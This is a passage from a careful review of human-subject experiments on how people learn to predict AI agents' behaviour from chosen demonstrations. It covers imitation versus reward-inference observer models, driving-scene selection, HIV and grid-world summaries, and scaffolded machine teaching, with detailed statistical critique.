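### Predicting from similar cases

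The imitating observer resembles a theory of how people sort things into categories. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) propose that people store the examples they have seen instead of learning a rule or an average for each category, and that a new item brings similar examples to mind. We can apply this exemplar theory to an agent by treating all the states where it takes the same action as a category.

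In this theory, similarity multiplies across features. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* notes that two items are therefore very similar only if they match on every component. Suppose each mismatch among the HIV simulator's six biomarkers multiplies similarity by 0.2. A patient in the summary who differs from a new patient on one biomarker has a similarity of 0.2 to that patient. Two patients who each differ on three have a combined similarity of 0.016, so the single close match counts for about 12 times as much. Counting matching biomarkers instead would favour the pair, by six to five. A designer who accepts the exemplar theory should therefore include close matches for the common kinds of patient, even if that leaves out the kinds in between.

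Lage and colleagues' imitator uses a Gaussian similarity that also multiplies across features. But their random field passes predictions along chains of states the observer has never seen, whereas an exemplar learner uses only remembered examples. The exemplar version seems more plausible for someone who has watched a dozen clips and has little idea what the other states look like.

Research on habits gives the imitator only limited support. Baker and colleagues cite Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) on the distinction between model-based choice, which works out the consequences of actions, and model-free choice, which relies on the rewards that actions have brought before. Model-free choice resembles imitation in needing no planning, but it concerns a person's own choices and learns from rewards that the person receives. Someone who watches a robot cross mud receives no reward from it, so applying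 the model-free system to observers is an extrapolation.

*Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat* provides more direct evidence. Participants predicted the actions of threatening virtual agents whose rewards depended on three features: blue trees, red ground and the character that the participant controlled. Afterwards, 99.3% of participants rated the agent's preferences more accurately than if they had learned nothing about them. A combination of goal inference and learning which actions the agent tended to take explained their predictions better than goal inference alone. The same person may therefore do both, so a designer can't simply estimate what share of an audience imitates and what share infers rewards.

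### From goals to trade-offs

Inverse planning has also predicted people's inferences well in settings other than the original mazes. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* lists beliefs, preferences, costs and habits among the things that such models infer much as people do. But in most of this work, observers have to infer something fairly simple. Baker's participants chose among three marked places, and the coloured tiles in the second experiment by Ho and colleagues were either safe or not. Ho and Griffiths point out that cognitive models tend to represent what people infer as discrete, structured things, while engineers use weights on continuous features.

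A policy summary often has to teach those weights. An observer who knows only that an agent dislikes mud more than walking can't predict whether it will take a four-step detour to avoid it. The study of virtual agents comes closest to testing whether people can learn weights, since it asked them to rate three features, but picking out the agent's favourite feature is easier than judging how much of one feature it would give up for another. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that teaching by demonstration was less likely than teaching in words to convey nuanced information, which probably includes the exact size of a penalty.

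Mazes also suit inverse planning unusually well. Baker and colleagues gave their models the penalty for each step and the result of each move. They didn't tell participants either of these, reasonably assuming that people already knew that longer walks take more effort. They suggest that people may have evolved to plan and interpret movement through space nearly optimally. A passenger in a self-driving car has comparable knowledge of braking and overtaking. Someone watching a program prescribe HIV drugs usually lacks such knowledge, so these experiments give little reason to expect that person to infer the program's goals.

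## Experiments with people on which observer model fits

The maze experiments compared models with people's judgements about clips the researchers had made up. For someone designing a policy summary, a more practical question is whether people predict an agent better after seeing examples chosen with an observer model. Huang and colleagues tested this with their self-driving car, and Lage and colleagues with the HIV simulator and the grid world.

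Measuring how much people learn from selected examples tests the observer model indirectly. If people learn more from examples selected for an imitator, they may well be imitating, but the examples could also help for another reason, such as happening to cover more kinds of situation.

### The self-driving car

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 30 who could not afterwards name the car's two possible goals, leaving 161. Each person saw the driving scenes selected for one observer model, one at a time, in the order the algorithm had picked them. One group saw the single scene from which an exact observer can learn everything. The other five groups saw longer sequences, each selected for a different model of approximate inference.

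Everyone then took the same prediction test on six new scenes: two of merging, two of coming up behind a slower car, and two of being tailgated. In each pair, the car's best trajectory followed opposite strategies in the two scenes, such as merging ahead of the other car in one and behind it in the other. Participants chose among four trajectories, two for each strategy, and rated their confidence.

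This format makes it hard to get a confidence score above zero. A participant who knows only that the car will merge behind the other car still has two trajectories to choose from. They will be right half the time, and because a wrong answer counts as minus the confidence rating, their average score will be zero. To score higher, they have to be able to tell a close merge from a roomy one.

Among the rough models, the distance measure seemed to matter a little (p = 0.07). People did best with scenes selected using physical distance and worst with those selected using reward distance. Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a candidate explanation of the car's driving if it would have produced similar-looking driving, even if the reward would differ. They also suggest that strategy distance did less well than physical distance because people notice the difference between a close merge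 and a roomy one.

Whether the modelled observer eliminated weights or downweighted them made no detectable difference, though elimination did very slightly better. They suggest this may be because keeping track of what is possible is easier than keeping track of a probability distribution.

The test on the distance measure has 163 degrees of freedom for error, more than 161 participants can supply if each counts once. The strategy-distance group probably appears twice in the analysis, since elimination and downweighting are identical for that group. If so, the analysis counts each of that group's answers as two independent pieces of evidence.

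### Did any model beat exact inference?

Scenes chosen with most of the approximate models taught people little better than scenes chosen with exact inference, even though there were more of them. The exception was elimination by physical distance, which did better than exact inference (p = 0.025). Huang and colleagues take this as support for their main hypothesis that allowing for approximate inference helps, though not every way of allowing for it works.

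They picked this model for the comparison because it had done best of the five on the same data. The best of five will look good partly by luck, and multiplying the p-value by five, the crudest correction, gives 0.125. But the simulations had already found physical distance to be the most robust choice across different observers, so its success with people was not a complete surprise.

The comparison also leaves unclear whether the exact-inference group did worse because their scene was chosen using the wrong observer model or because they saw only one scene, so that at most one of the six test questions called for a strategy they had watched. Huang and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of scenes a group saw and how well it did (r = 0.03). This is some evidence that the number of scenes didn't matter, but the sequences differed in much more than length, so it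 doesn't settle how much a second or third well-chosen scene would have helped this group.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether selecting scenes is better than letting people watch whatever the car happens to do. They recruited another 33 people, of whom 28 passed the attention check, and showed them eight random scenes. They chose eight, the most that any other group had seen, because most scenes are uninformative.

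To avoid using an unusually good or bad random sequence, the researchers generated 1,000, ranked them by how much an exact observer would learn, and used the middle one. The simulated exact observer learned the true weights perfectly from that sequence, so at least half of the 1,000 must have tied for the top rank. The ranking therefore could not separate sequences that are good for an ordinary person from mediocre ones.

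People taught with the best rough model scored higher than the random group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). People taught with exact inference seemed to do worse than the random group. With about 28 people in each group, a comparison has an 80% chance of reaching significance only if the true difference is at least around three quarters of a standard deviation. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from selecting scenes, so it can't rule one out.

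### Showing both things the car might do

Huang and colleagues found that people did well on questions about a strategy if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had seen the car merge behind but never ahead tended to think it always merged behind.

They turned this into a count of helpful scenes. If a summary contains x examples of the strategy that a test scene calls for, the count is x. If it contains none but has y examples of the opposite strategy, the count is −y. A summary with two merges behind and none ahead scores 2 for the merge-behind question and −2 for the merge-ahead question. The correlation between this count and the average confidence scores was 0.83.

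That correlation is very high, but Huang and colleagues devised the count after looking at the same answers it correlates with. The test format also makes one-sided teaching look bad. Someone who is sure that the car always merges behind has to guess between two trajectories on the merge-behind question and always gets the merge-ahead question wrong. Over both questions they are right a quarter of the time, the same as someone who guesses on both. But they average −3 if they rate their confidence at 6, while a guesser who rates theirs at 2 averages −1.

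Both an imitating observer who judges similarity by the type of scene and an observer who infers rewards may overgeneralise in this way, so the mistake alone doesn't show which model fits people better. In the delivery robot example, suppose an exact IRL observer starts with whole-number penalties for mud from 0 to 6, all equally likely, and the true penalty is 3. With that penalty, the robot would cross a patch of mud to save four steps. The observer initially gives this a probability of about 64% (counting the penalty of 4, where the robot is indifferent, as half). Seeing only the two-step detour leaves penalties of 2 to 6, and the probability drops to 50%. Seeing the crossing as well raises it to 83%.

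Meanwhile the probability of the true penalty, which the selection algorithm maximises, rises at every step, from 1/7 to 1/5 to 1/3. So a demonstration can raise this probability and still make people worse at one kind of question. The coverage finding may therefore reflect a fault in the objective as much as in the observer model.

Huang and colleagues responded by adding a second term to the objective:

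maximise P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + λ × (number of strategies shown)

The coverage weight λ (not the λ in the downweighting model) stays at zero until another scene would hardly raise the probability of the true weights. Then it becomes positive, and the algorithm uses the observer model to pick the best scene for each strategy that is still missing.

Huang and colleagues recruited 63 more people, of whom 53 passed the attention check, for two new groups. One group saw scenes selected with the best rough model plus coverage. The other saw random scenes with coverage, one from each of the eight combinations of scene type and strategy. The researchers compared both groups with the earlier groups whose scenes were selected without coverage.

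Of the four groups, the one with both the observer model and coverage did best, and it beat random scenes (p = 0.049). Random scenes with coverage did not significantly beat random scenes without it (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage and the observer model each help, and that the improvement is largest with both. They note that they did not correct the significant result for the number of hypotheses they tested.

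Those two p-values make the evidence for the observer model look stronger than it is. One group differed significantly from the random baseline and the other didn't, but that does not mean the two groups differed significantly from each other, and Huang and colleagues report no direct comparison. A designer might do nearly as well by showing one example of every strategy, without any model of the observer.

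The overall test for coverage is reported as F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but that F value gives a p-value of about 0.18. The 1.82 may be a t statistic mislabelled as F, since a t of 1.82 is equivalent to an F of about 3.3 and gives p = 0.07. Either way, the result is not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

This is a fairer test than the correlation because the new participants had not contributed to the data that suggested coverage. But they answered the same six questions, which included exactly one for each strategy, and coverage guarantees an example of each strategy. A passenger's real journeys would not be balanced like that. Most would involve no conflict with another car, and one strategy might occur far more often than its opposite.

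In a workshop abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, Huang, Held and colleagues also argue that models of noisy inference can help but that coverage is important too. Huang and colleagues are more cautious about the models in the 2019 journal version of the driving study. They write that choosing the right model is key, that their candidates do not seem to fully capture how people extrapolate, and that they use the findings to build a stronger model of human learning. Huang's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, also covers the project and adds an analysis of what happens when the real observer considers different features than assumed or has a different tolerance.

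A more basic objection is that no single model may be right for everyone. The driving study gave each person one sequence and compared group averages, so it could find only the model that works best on average. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that a robot should not use the same model for everyone. They propose that it keep a probability for each way a person might learn and update these probabilities from that person's responses. They tested the idea only on simulated people.

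### Patients and coloured squares

Huang and colleagues compared ways of inferring rewards, while Lage and colleagues asked whether people infer rewards at all or imitate the agent instead. They recruited 147 people, also on Mechanical Turk, and paid them $1.50 plus a bonus of up to $1 for correct predictions. Seventy-two predicted which treatment an agent would give to HIV patients, and 75 predicted an agent's moves on the nine-by-nine grid of coloured squares. In each world, about half the participants saw the IL summary and the rest saw the IRL summary.

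Lage and colleagues left out Pac-Man because they expected people to already have opinions about how to play it. In the HIV task, they also disguised the names of the disease, drugs and biomarkers so nobody could rely on medical knowledge. They expected people to infer goals less in this task, where it is hard to know what each action leads to.

Participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They then saw the summary, practised on three predictions, and made nine more by choosing actions from drop-down lists. The summary stayed on the screen throughout, so memory played little part. At the end they briefly described how they had made their predictions. One researcher sorted these descriptions into imitation, reward inference or neither, and a second checked the sorting.

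In the HIV task, 78% of participants described something like imitation, typically looking for the patient in the summary whose blood tests were most similar. Only one participant's description counted as reward inference. People who saw the IL summary got 45% of their predictions right, against 33% for those who saw the IRL summary (p < 0.001). That is about four correct answers out of nine rather than three, where guessing would give a little over two.

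In the grid world, participants did about equally well with the two summaries, with 38% correct for the IL summary and 37% for the IRL summary. Lage and colleagues report p = 0.24 for this comparison, but their test statistic implies a two-tailed p-value of about 0.5 or more, which is even weaker evidence of a difference. About 27% of participants described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest wrote something too vague to classify.

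In the grid world, people's accuracy varied much more with how they described their reasoning than with the summary they saw. Those who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and those who described imitation got 27%. The overall average implies that the unclassified people, who could not explain what they were doing, also got roughly 27%.

### People beside the simulated observers

The table sets people's scores beside those of the simulated observers on the same nine questions.

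| World | Summary chosen for | People | Simulated imitator | Simulated IRL observer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | Imitator | 45% | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| HIV simulator | IRL observer | 33% | 33% | 78% | 25% |
| Grid world | Imitator | 38% | 78% | 22% | 20% |
| Grid world | IRL observer | 37% | 11% | 100% | 20% |

In the HIV task, both people and the simulated imitator did better with the IL summary than with the IRL summary, while the simulated IRL observer did much better with the IRL summary. People matched the imitator's score on the IRL summary but scored well below it on the IL summary, which was designed for imitators.

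In the grid world, neither program comes close to matching the participants' results, and a mixture of the two can't explain them either. If each person reasoned like one of the programs, the 38% on the IL summary would mean that about 29% of people were imitators, while the 37% on the IRL summary would mean that about 71% were. Random assignment should have given both groups a similar mix.

Adding a third type of observer who simply guesses would make the averages fit, and some participants did guess. One wrote "I completely guessed" about the grid world and another "I basically gave up" about the HIV task. But individual performance still doesn't match the simulation, in which an IRL observer gets 22% right with the IL summary and 100% with the IRL summary. Lage and colleagues found no difference between the two summaries among participants who described inferring a goal. There were only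 20 such people, 8 of whom had seen the IL summary, but a gap as wide as the simulated one should still have shown up.

This supports the suspicion, raised by Brown and Niekum's results, that the simulated IRL observer was unusually bad at learning from isolated steps. People did not have this difficulty. One participant who had seen the IL summary wrote that they were "trying to make the fastest path to a blue square". The isolated arrows and the squares where the agent stopped were enough for the participant to infer this goal.

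These participants also inferred less than the observer in the IRL model, who works out a reward for each of the five colours. Most of them found one colour the agent liked and assumed it would take the shortest route there. Baker and colleagues studied this kind of goal inference, and it worked here because one colour was worth far more than the others. The participants' success doesn't show whether people could learn how much mud a robot would cross to save four steps. Their strategy may also explain why they got only about six of nine questions right, since the shortest route to a blue square can pass over a colour the agent avoids.

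The human imitators did much worse than the program. Some considered only what the agent usually did on squares of the same colour, ignoring the neighbouring colours that the program took into account. Others used information the program didn't have, copying the arrows on nearby squares or noticing that the arrows in a column mostly pointed the same way. One thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it chose its moves only by colour.

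On a single map, a nearby arrow is a decent clue to the agent's move, because neighbouring squares often lead to the same destination. Lage and colleagues think that habits like going by position may explain why people did better with the mismatched summaries than the programs did. These habits would be useless on a different map, and the study did not test people on one.

In the HIV task, participants also differed in how they measured similarity. The program compared the values of the six biomarkers, which people saw as a coloured bar chart. Some people compared the heights of the bars, and others compared the shape of the whole chart. One looked for charts that resembled an upside-down parabola. This person would find two patients similar if their charts had the same shape at different heights, even though the program would calculate a large difference between them.

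A designer who plans to use an imitating observer model therefore has to find out which similarities people notice. What they notice may depend on something as incidental as the order of the bars. The program's 67% and 78% show what a good imitator could learn, not what people would learn.

### How much the summary type explains

Lage and colleagues conclude that people use different models in different contexts, and that matching the summary to the model can improve their predictions. Only the HIV result showed a benefit from matching, and it comes from one IL summary and one IRL summary. Lage and colleagues chose both summaries and the nine questions because matching had made a difference for the simulated observers.

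Testing only summaries that the model expects to differ in how well they work is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but it doesn't show how often the effect occurs.

The very low p-value means that another 72 people would probably show the same difference with the same two summaries. The experiment tested only one pair, so we don't know whether the difference would appear with another.

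The two HIV summaries also differed in layout. The IL summary showed 12 separate patients' charts, while the IRL summary showed four sequences of three consecutive charts, with a border around each sequence. As in the simulations, imitators may have learned less from the sequences because they contained fewer distinct cases. But people may also have found the sequences harder to read, or wondered what the borders meant. The experiment can't separate these explanations. A version that showed the same 12 charts with and without the borders could separate them.

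In the grid world, the layout of the summaries may have affected how people reasoned. The IRL summary drew six connected paths of four moves, each in its own colour, while the IL summary scattered single arrows over the grid. People who see a connected path may ask where it leads. Going by the descriptions in Lage and colleagues' appendix, 12 of the 16 classifiable people who saw paths described a goal, compared with 8 of the 18 who saw scattered arrows. With so few people, this could easily be chance. If it isn't, the designer's choice of summary partly determines which observer model is right, and a model fixed in advance can't account for that.

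The appendix classifies 14 grid-world answers as imitation, but the statistical test uses 11 people. Some of the classifications are also debatable. One participant looked at "the color of the squares they mostly preferred to move toward" and predicted moves from that. This sounds a lot like inferring a reward, but the answer is coded as unclassified. The only HIV answer coded as reward inference describes which bars a treatment raises and lowers, which is closer to learning how the treatment works than to inferring the agent's reward.

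A larger problem with comparing 66% and 27% is that people described their approach after making the predictions. Someone who had spotted that the agent always goes to blue squares could say so, and would also have answered most of the questions correctly. People who had looked for a goal and failed to find one would probably write that they had gone with their gut. The reward-inference group therefore consists mostly of people who found the goal. The gap shows that finding the goal helps a great deal, but not that telling an imitator to look for one would more than double their score.

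The two worlds differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what makes people imitate. The HIV task had unfamiliar quantities, hidden rules about what each action does, a different display and a shorter summary. Lage and colleagues suggest that familiarity may be part of the reason. If so, disguising the HIV task made participants less likely to infer the agent's goals, and a doctor who knew the drugs' names and what they do to viral load might reason quite differently about the same agent. The people who would supervise a treatment program are more like that doctor than like the participants.

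Both studies judge the models by average scores, which discard some of the most useful evidence. Two observers can each get three of nine questions right and still give different answers to all nine. Each of Lage's programs gives a definite answer to every question, even those it gets wrong, so a researcher could check whether people make the same mistakes an imitator would. Researchers could make the same check in the driving study by comparing the trajectories people wrongly chose with those each rough observer would find most probable. This would test the observer models directly, question by question, even in cases like the grid world where the summaries tie.

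## Experiments on ordering demonstrations by what the observer expects

SCOT chooses demonstrations for an observer who makes exact inferences, but a person may need easier demonstrations first. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lee, Admoni and Simmons kept the IRL observer and changed the order and appearance of the demonstrations. In 2022 they also changed how the algorithm calculates what each demonstration teaches.

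### Easy demonstrations first

The 2021 algorithm assumes that the more a demonstration teaches an exact observer, the harder it is for a person to learn from. It measures how much a demonstration teaches by the area of the sphere of reward weights still possible afterwards, where a smaller area means it teaches more. SCOT's choices go at the end of the summary, and the earlier demonstrations prepare people for them, a kind of support teachers call scaffolding. To choose the earlier ones, the algorithm sorts every possible demonstration by area (25,600 in the delivery world), groups them into clusters, and takes candidates from every other cluster so that successive demonstrations clearly differ in how much they teach.

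The choice among the candidates then depends on two visual rules. The first gives priority to the map most similar to the previous one, so that a single extra patch of mud stands out as the reason for a different route. The second gives priority to the map with the least clutter, such as mud the robot would never go near.

Lee and colleagues ran two studies, with 54 and 108 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Everyone worked through three small grid worlds disguised with abstract shapes and colours. One was a version of the delivery world, another had two goals with different rewards, and the third had a skateboard that the agent could pick up to reduce the penalty for each later step. In each world, participants watched demonstrations and then drew the agent's best route on six new maps (two easy, two medium and two hard). A route counted as correct only if it earned the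 maximum reward.

The first study showed people two or three demonstrations per world and compared SCOT's with less informative ones. People who saw SCOT's demonstrations got 61% of the tests right, against 65% for moderately informative ones and 67% for the least informative. With 18 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. But SCOT's demonstrations showed no sign of the advantage they would have given an exact observer, and the more the demonstrations should have taught people, the less informative people rated them.

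In the second study, people saw five demonstrations per world. One group saw them from easy to hard, another saw the same ones in reverse, and a third saw only highly informative ones. The two orders gave almost identical results. The third group did better on the hard tests than the easy-to-hard group (46% against 34%, p = 0.05) and slightly, but not significantly, worse on the easy and medium tests. Lee and colleagues point out that people did best on tests that resembled what they had watched, as they would if some of them were imitating.

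The visual rules helped more. On hard tests, people who saw simple, similar maps got 45% right, against 31% for people who saw cluttered, dissimilar ones (p < 0.001). The rules made no detectable difference on easier tests or overall. The algorithm had made the comparison maps as cluttered and dissimilar as possible, so the result is stronger evidence that bad visuals hurt than that these rules beat ordinary visuals.

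People also rated the simple, similar maps as more puzzling and more effortful. They couldn't go back to earlier demonstrations, and some seem to have mistaken two similar maps for the same one. One participant thought that the same distance to the goal had produced two different outcomes. In later studies, people could rewatch earlier demonstrations.

In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) reanalysed these results separately for each world. Both effects on the hard tests held only in the skateboard world. There, people who saw only informative demonstrations got 61% of the hard tests right, compared with 39% for those who saw the easy-to-hard sequence. People who saw good visuals got 62% right, compared with 33% for those without them.

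The skateboard world probably differed because people had to plan the whole route, adding the distance to the skateboard to the distance from there to the goal, whereas in the delivery world they can judge each patch of mud separately. In the 2022 version, the agent lost 1 for each step on foot and 0.175 for each step on the skateboard. Few people would guess from a couple of examples that an agent three steps from its goal should walk two steps in the wrong direction to fetch the skateboard, but it then loses 2.875 instead of 3, if we ignore the act of picking the skateboard up.

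### Signs of imitation, and a flaw in the measure

Some participants in the 2021 studies explained their ratings, and two people independently classified the 47 relevant comments. The two classifiers put 25 and 27 comments under reward inference, 7 and 9 under imitation, and the rest under "unclear". One participant described most of the effort as "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage". The tutorials had named the reward features and explained that they determined the score, which may have encouraged people to think about rewards.

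Reward inference accounted for 32% of the classifications in the first study, where people saw two or three demonstrations per world, and 68% in the second, where they saw five. Lee and colleagues suggest that people may imitate more when a task is unfamiliar, as Lage and colleagues had proposed. If so, a longer summary might change how people generalise as well as how much they know. But the comments were optional and few.

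Pilots also revealed faults in the area measure. In the 2021 worlds, the agent could leave immediately if finishing the task would lose more reward than it gained. These exits often produced only one inequality and left half the sphere, so the algorithm treated them as easy, but people found them hard to understand. Lee suggests that participants were looking for the best way to finish the task and did not ask whether finishing was worthwhile.

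Another fault was that the algorithm ignored what the observer already believed, so it gave a repeated demonstration the same value as its first showing. Lee and colleagues had to filter the demonstrations and tests by hand to compensate.

### The route the observer expected

In 2022, Lee and colleagues argued that what people learn from a route depends on the route they expected. Someone who has seen only the delivery robot's two-step detour may well expect another on a map where the detour takes four steps, so they learn something when the robot drives straight through.

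The one-action deviations used in standard IRL leave out this expected detour, so the method can underestimate what people learn. It can also overestimate what they learn, because it includes routes that no reward weights would produce and that people would therefore never compare with the real one.

Changing several actions at a time would cover more of the routes people expect, but an earlier workshop paper, *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), explains why this is impractical. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of actions changed, and many of them add only inequalities that are looser than the ones already found. The delivery world has six actions, so there are 7,776 possible sequences of five, and the algorithm would have to try them from every square on the robot's route.

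The 2022 algorithm instead works out which routes the observer might expect, and compares the robot's route with those:

1. Start with the set of reward weights that the observer might believe in. This could be the whole sphere. In the experiment, it was the half in which steps lose reward.
2. Draw a random sample of weights from the set.
3. For every map the designer could show, and every weight vector in the sample, plan the route that the robot would take if those were its true weights. This is the route that an observer with those beliefs would expect.
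4. Compare the feature counts of the robot's real route with those of the expected one, which gives the inequality w·(μ(real) − μ(expected)) ≥ 0. If the two routes are the same, the observer learns nothing from the comparison.
5. For each map, combine the inequalities from the whole sample and divide the area of the set before the demonstration by the area left after it.
6. Show the demonstration with the largest ratio, remove the weights it rules out, and draw a new sample from the rest. Repeat until no demonstration has a ratio above 1.

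(The 2022 paper prints the stopping value as 0, which this ratio can never reach. Lee corrects it to 1 in his thesis.)

The algorithm uses a ratio because the difference in area can mislead when the set is long and thin. Halving the length of a thin strip removes little area, but it may settle half of what the observer still doesn't know.

Suppose the observer has seen the delivery robot take the two-step detour and so believes that a patch of mud is at least as bad as two steps. The sample contains penalties of 2.5, 5 and 8, and the designer can choose among three maps.

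| | One patch, two extra steps to go round | Wider mud, four extra steps | Widest mud, six extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's real route | Round | Through | Through |
| Expected if the penalty is 2.5 | Round | Through | Through |
| Expected if the penalty is 5 | Round | Round | Through |
| Expected if the penalty is 8 | Round | Round | Round |
| What the observer learns | Nothing | Penalty at most 4 | Penalty at most 6 |
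| Area before ÷ area after | 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The algorithm shows the middle map. It assigns no value to repeating the first demonstration, which fixes the 2021 fault. It also assigns value to the widest patch of mud, from which standard IRL learned nothing about the upper limit.

However, the algorithm combines the inequalities from the whole sample, as if the observer had held all those beliefs at once. A real person may have only one guess. Someone who guesses 2.5 expects the robot to do what it does on all three maps and might learn nothing from any of them, but the algorithm assumes that they have ruled out every penalty above 4. Lee and colleagues criticise standard IRL for assuming that people consider many alternatives, but their own method makes the same assumption to some extent.

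### Introducing reward features gradually

The 2022 study also tested a second kind of scaffolding, in which early demonstrations involve only some of the reward features. In the delivery world, the first demonstrations would show how the robot trades off mud against steps, the next would show how it trades off recharging against steps, and the last would involve all three. Each stage needs at least two features because a demonstration can only show how bad mud is compared with something else.

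The algorithm decides the order by counting how often each feature appears in the inequalities from all possible demonstrations. It hides the rarest features first, since the common ones are more useful for comparison. At each stage it discards every demonstration that would teach something about a hidden feature, then selects from the rest as before.

This is simple with three features, but Lee notes that the number of stages grows exponentially. If every combination of two or more features has its own stage, ten features need 1,013 stages, far more than anyone would sit through. (Many stages might have nothing new to teach, but the algorithm would still have to check them.)

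### What people learned

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people, again through Prolific, and excluded four whose answers were unusually poor. They assigned people to four groups, combining two ways of valuing demonstrations (the 2021 method and the new one) with two ways of introducing features (gradually or all together). All four groups saw simple, similar maps.

Participants again saw three worlds: the delivery world, the skateboard world, and one with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties. The researchers told them which features mattered and let them rewatch the demonstrations. Participants saw five demonstrations in the delivery and tile worlds and seven in the skateboard world, then predicted the robot's route on six new maps in each world. In theory, all four sets of demonstrations taught the same amount by the end.

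The new method made no detectable difference overall (p = 0.49). People who saw its demonstrations did worse on easy tests than people taught with the 2021 method (83% against 90%, p = 0.002) and better on hard ones (44% against 37%, p = 0.048). Each person took six easy tests and six hard ones, so people taught with the new method got on average about 0.4 fewer easy tests right and 0.4 more hard ones.

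They also found that the new demonstrations took more effort. They rewatched them slightly more often (1.23 viewings on average, against 1.15) and took longer over each test. The two groups did not differ significantly in how informative they rated the demonstrations.

Introducing features gradually had no significant effect on test scores, effort or perceived informativeness. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features may be too few for it to help. But there was a large difference among the four groups that the average doesn't show.

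| How the algorithm valued demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes (2021) | Together | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action changes (2021) | Gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Expected routes (2022) | Together | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Expected routes (2022) | Gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

The group that saw the new demonstrations with all features together accounted for the whole loss on easy tests, where it did significantly worse than each of the other groups. The group that had both changes did as well as any other on the easy tests and scored highest on the hard ones. The four groups' overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), so the experiment doesn't establish that the combination is better. The results suggest that the new method harmed performance on easy tests only when it introduced all the features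 at once.

The worst group also didn't see the algorithm's first choices, because with those it would have finished in fewer demonstrations than the other groups saw. To keep the numbers equal, the researchers made it choose demonstrations with 70% of the best available gain in the delivery and skateboard worlds. People might have coped better with its first choices, or worse, since those would have differed even more from what they expected.

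When Lee separated the worlds in his thesis, the skateboard world again accounted for the main results. The new method scored 49% against 27% on that world's hard tests, but 59% against 77% on its easy tests. Averaged over the three worlds, these gaps contribute about 7 and 6 percentage points, nearly all of the differences in the full study.

Reported effort, by contrast, rose significantly only in the tile world. Extra effort alone therefore probably does not explain why people did better on hard tests, though the overall results might suggest that it does.

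This pattern is odd if people are inferring reward weights, because someone who has worked out the weights precisely enough to pass the hard tests should normally pass the easy ones too. Lee proposes that people may have been imitating the demonstrations instead. Those most relevant to the hard tests came last, so people could have remembered and copied them while forgetting the earlier ones. He also suggests that the sequence moved too fast for some learners, a problem that teaching with tests and feedback tries to solve.

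### Predicting which tests people will fail

Researchers who sort tests into easy and hard need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the participants' answers. The 2021 studies used the area measure in reverse, counting a test as easy if many reward weights would produce the right route, because an observer can then find it with only a vague idea of the weights. Participants got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

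But difficulty also depends on what the observer already believes. About 7% of the weights on the sphere would make the robot take the two-step detour, and about 46% would make it cross the wider mud, so by area alone the crossing is much easier to predict. For someone who has just watched the detour, the detour is easier to predict, because all the weights they still consider possible would produce it and only about 47% would produce the crossing.

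The 2022 measure of test difficulty is the overlap between the weights the observer might hold and the weights that yield the right answer, with less overlap meaning a harder test. Lee and colleagues calculated this overlap for every possible map in each world and grouped the maps into five clusters. They took easy tests from the cluster with the most overlap, medium ones from the middle cluster and hard ones from the cluster with the least.

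Participants got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were also less confident about harder tests.

The measure clearly predicted which tests people would fail, although the demonstrations chosen with the same kind of model hardly improved their scores. This is possible because the measure assumes only that people fail when few of the weights they might hold produce the right route, while the teaching method also assumes that people rule out all the weights that each demonstration contradicts. The experiment gives little support to that second assumption.

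The difficulty measure only works if people learn less than the teaching method assumes. By the end, every group had seen enough for an exact observer to predict the robot's behaviour on any map. For that observer, every test would have complete overlap, so none would be hard. Lee and colleagues instead calculated the overlap by assuming that people would know only whether each feature was good or bad. The scores fit that assumption much better, since participants got fewer than half of the hard tests right.

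A designer could use the overlap to find situations where people are likely to misjudge an agent, and warn them about those directly. But the results don't show that people infer rewards. A hard test is often one where two routes lose nearly the same amount, and an imitator who compares maps by their general appearance would struggle with those too. Nor is there evidence that allowing for the observer's beliefs improved the predictions, because the simpler 2021 measure separated its tests just as well. (The two studies used different tests, so they don't compare the measures directly.)

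The scoring may also exaggerate how much these errors matter. In the skateboard example, someone who walks straight to the goal loses only 0.125 more reward than the agent, but gets the test wrong.

A stricter check would use the size of the overlap as well as its rank. If each person held one set of weights, drawn at random from those the model allows, about 40% of people should pass a test with 40% overlap. Unlike a comparison across three broad levels of difficulty, comparing this prediction with the actual score on each test would show whether the model correctly estimates how much people know.

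## Experiments that adapt the demonstrations to each observer

A designer who fixes the demonstrations in advance has to assume that everyone learns what each one teaches. Lee and colleagues suspected that this assumption had failed in their 2022 experiment. People taught with the new method did worse on the easy tests, perhaps because the sequence moved past the early ideas too quickly. In their 2024 study, they put tests between the demonstrations and used each person's mistakes to decide what that person saw next.

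### Absorbing a wrong answer

A designer can't use an exact observer model to learn from a person's mistake. Suppose someone has watched the delivery robot take its two-step detour, so under the model they believe that a patch of mud is at least as bad as two steps. They are then tested on a map where avoiding two patches in a row takes two extra steps. The robot goes round and loses 2 instead of 6, but the person draws a route straight through. That route makes sense only if they think two patches are no worse than two steps, so that each patch has a penalty of at most 1. No penalty is both at least 2 and at most 1, so the model has no candidates left. The designer knows that something went wrong but can no longer use the model to estimate what the person believes.

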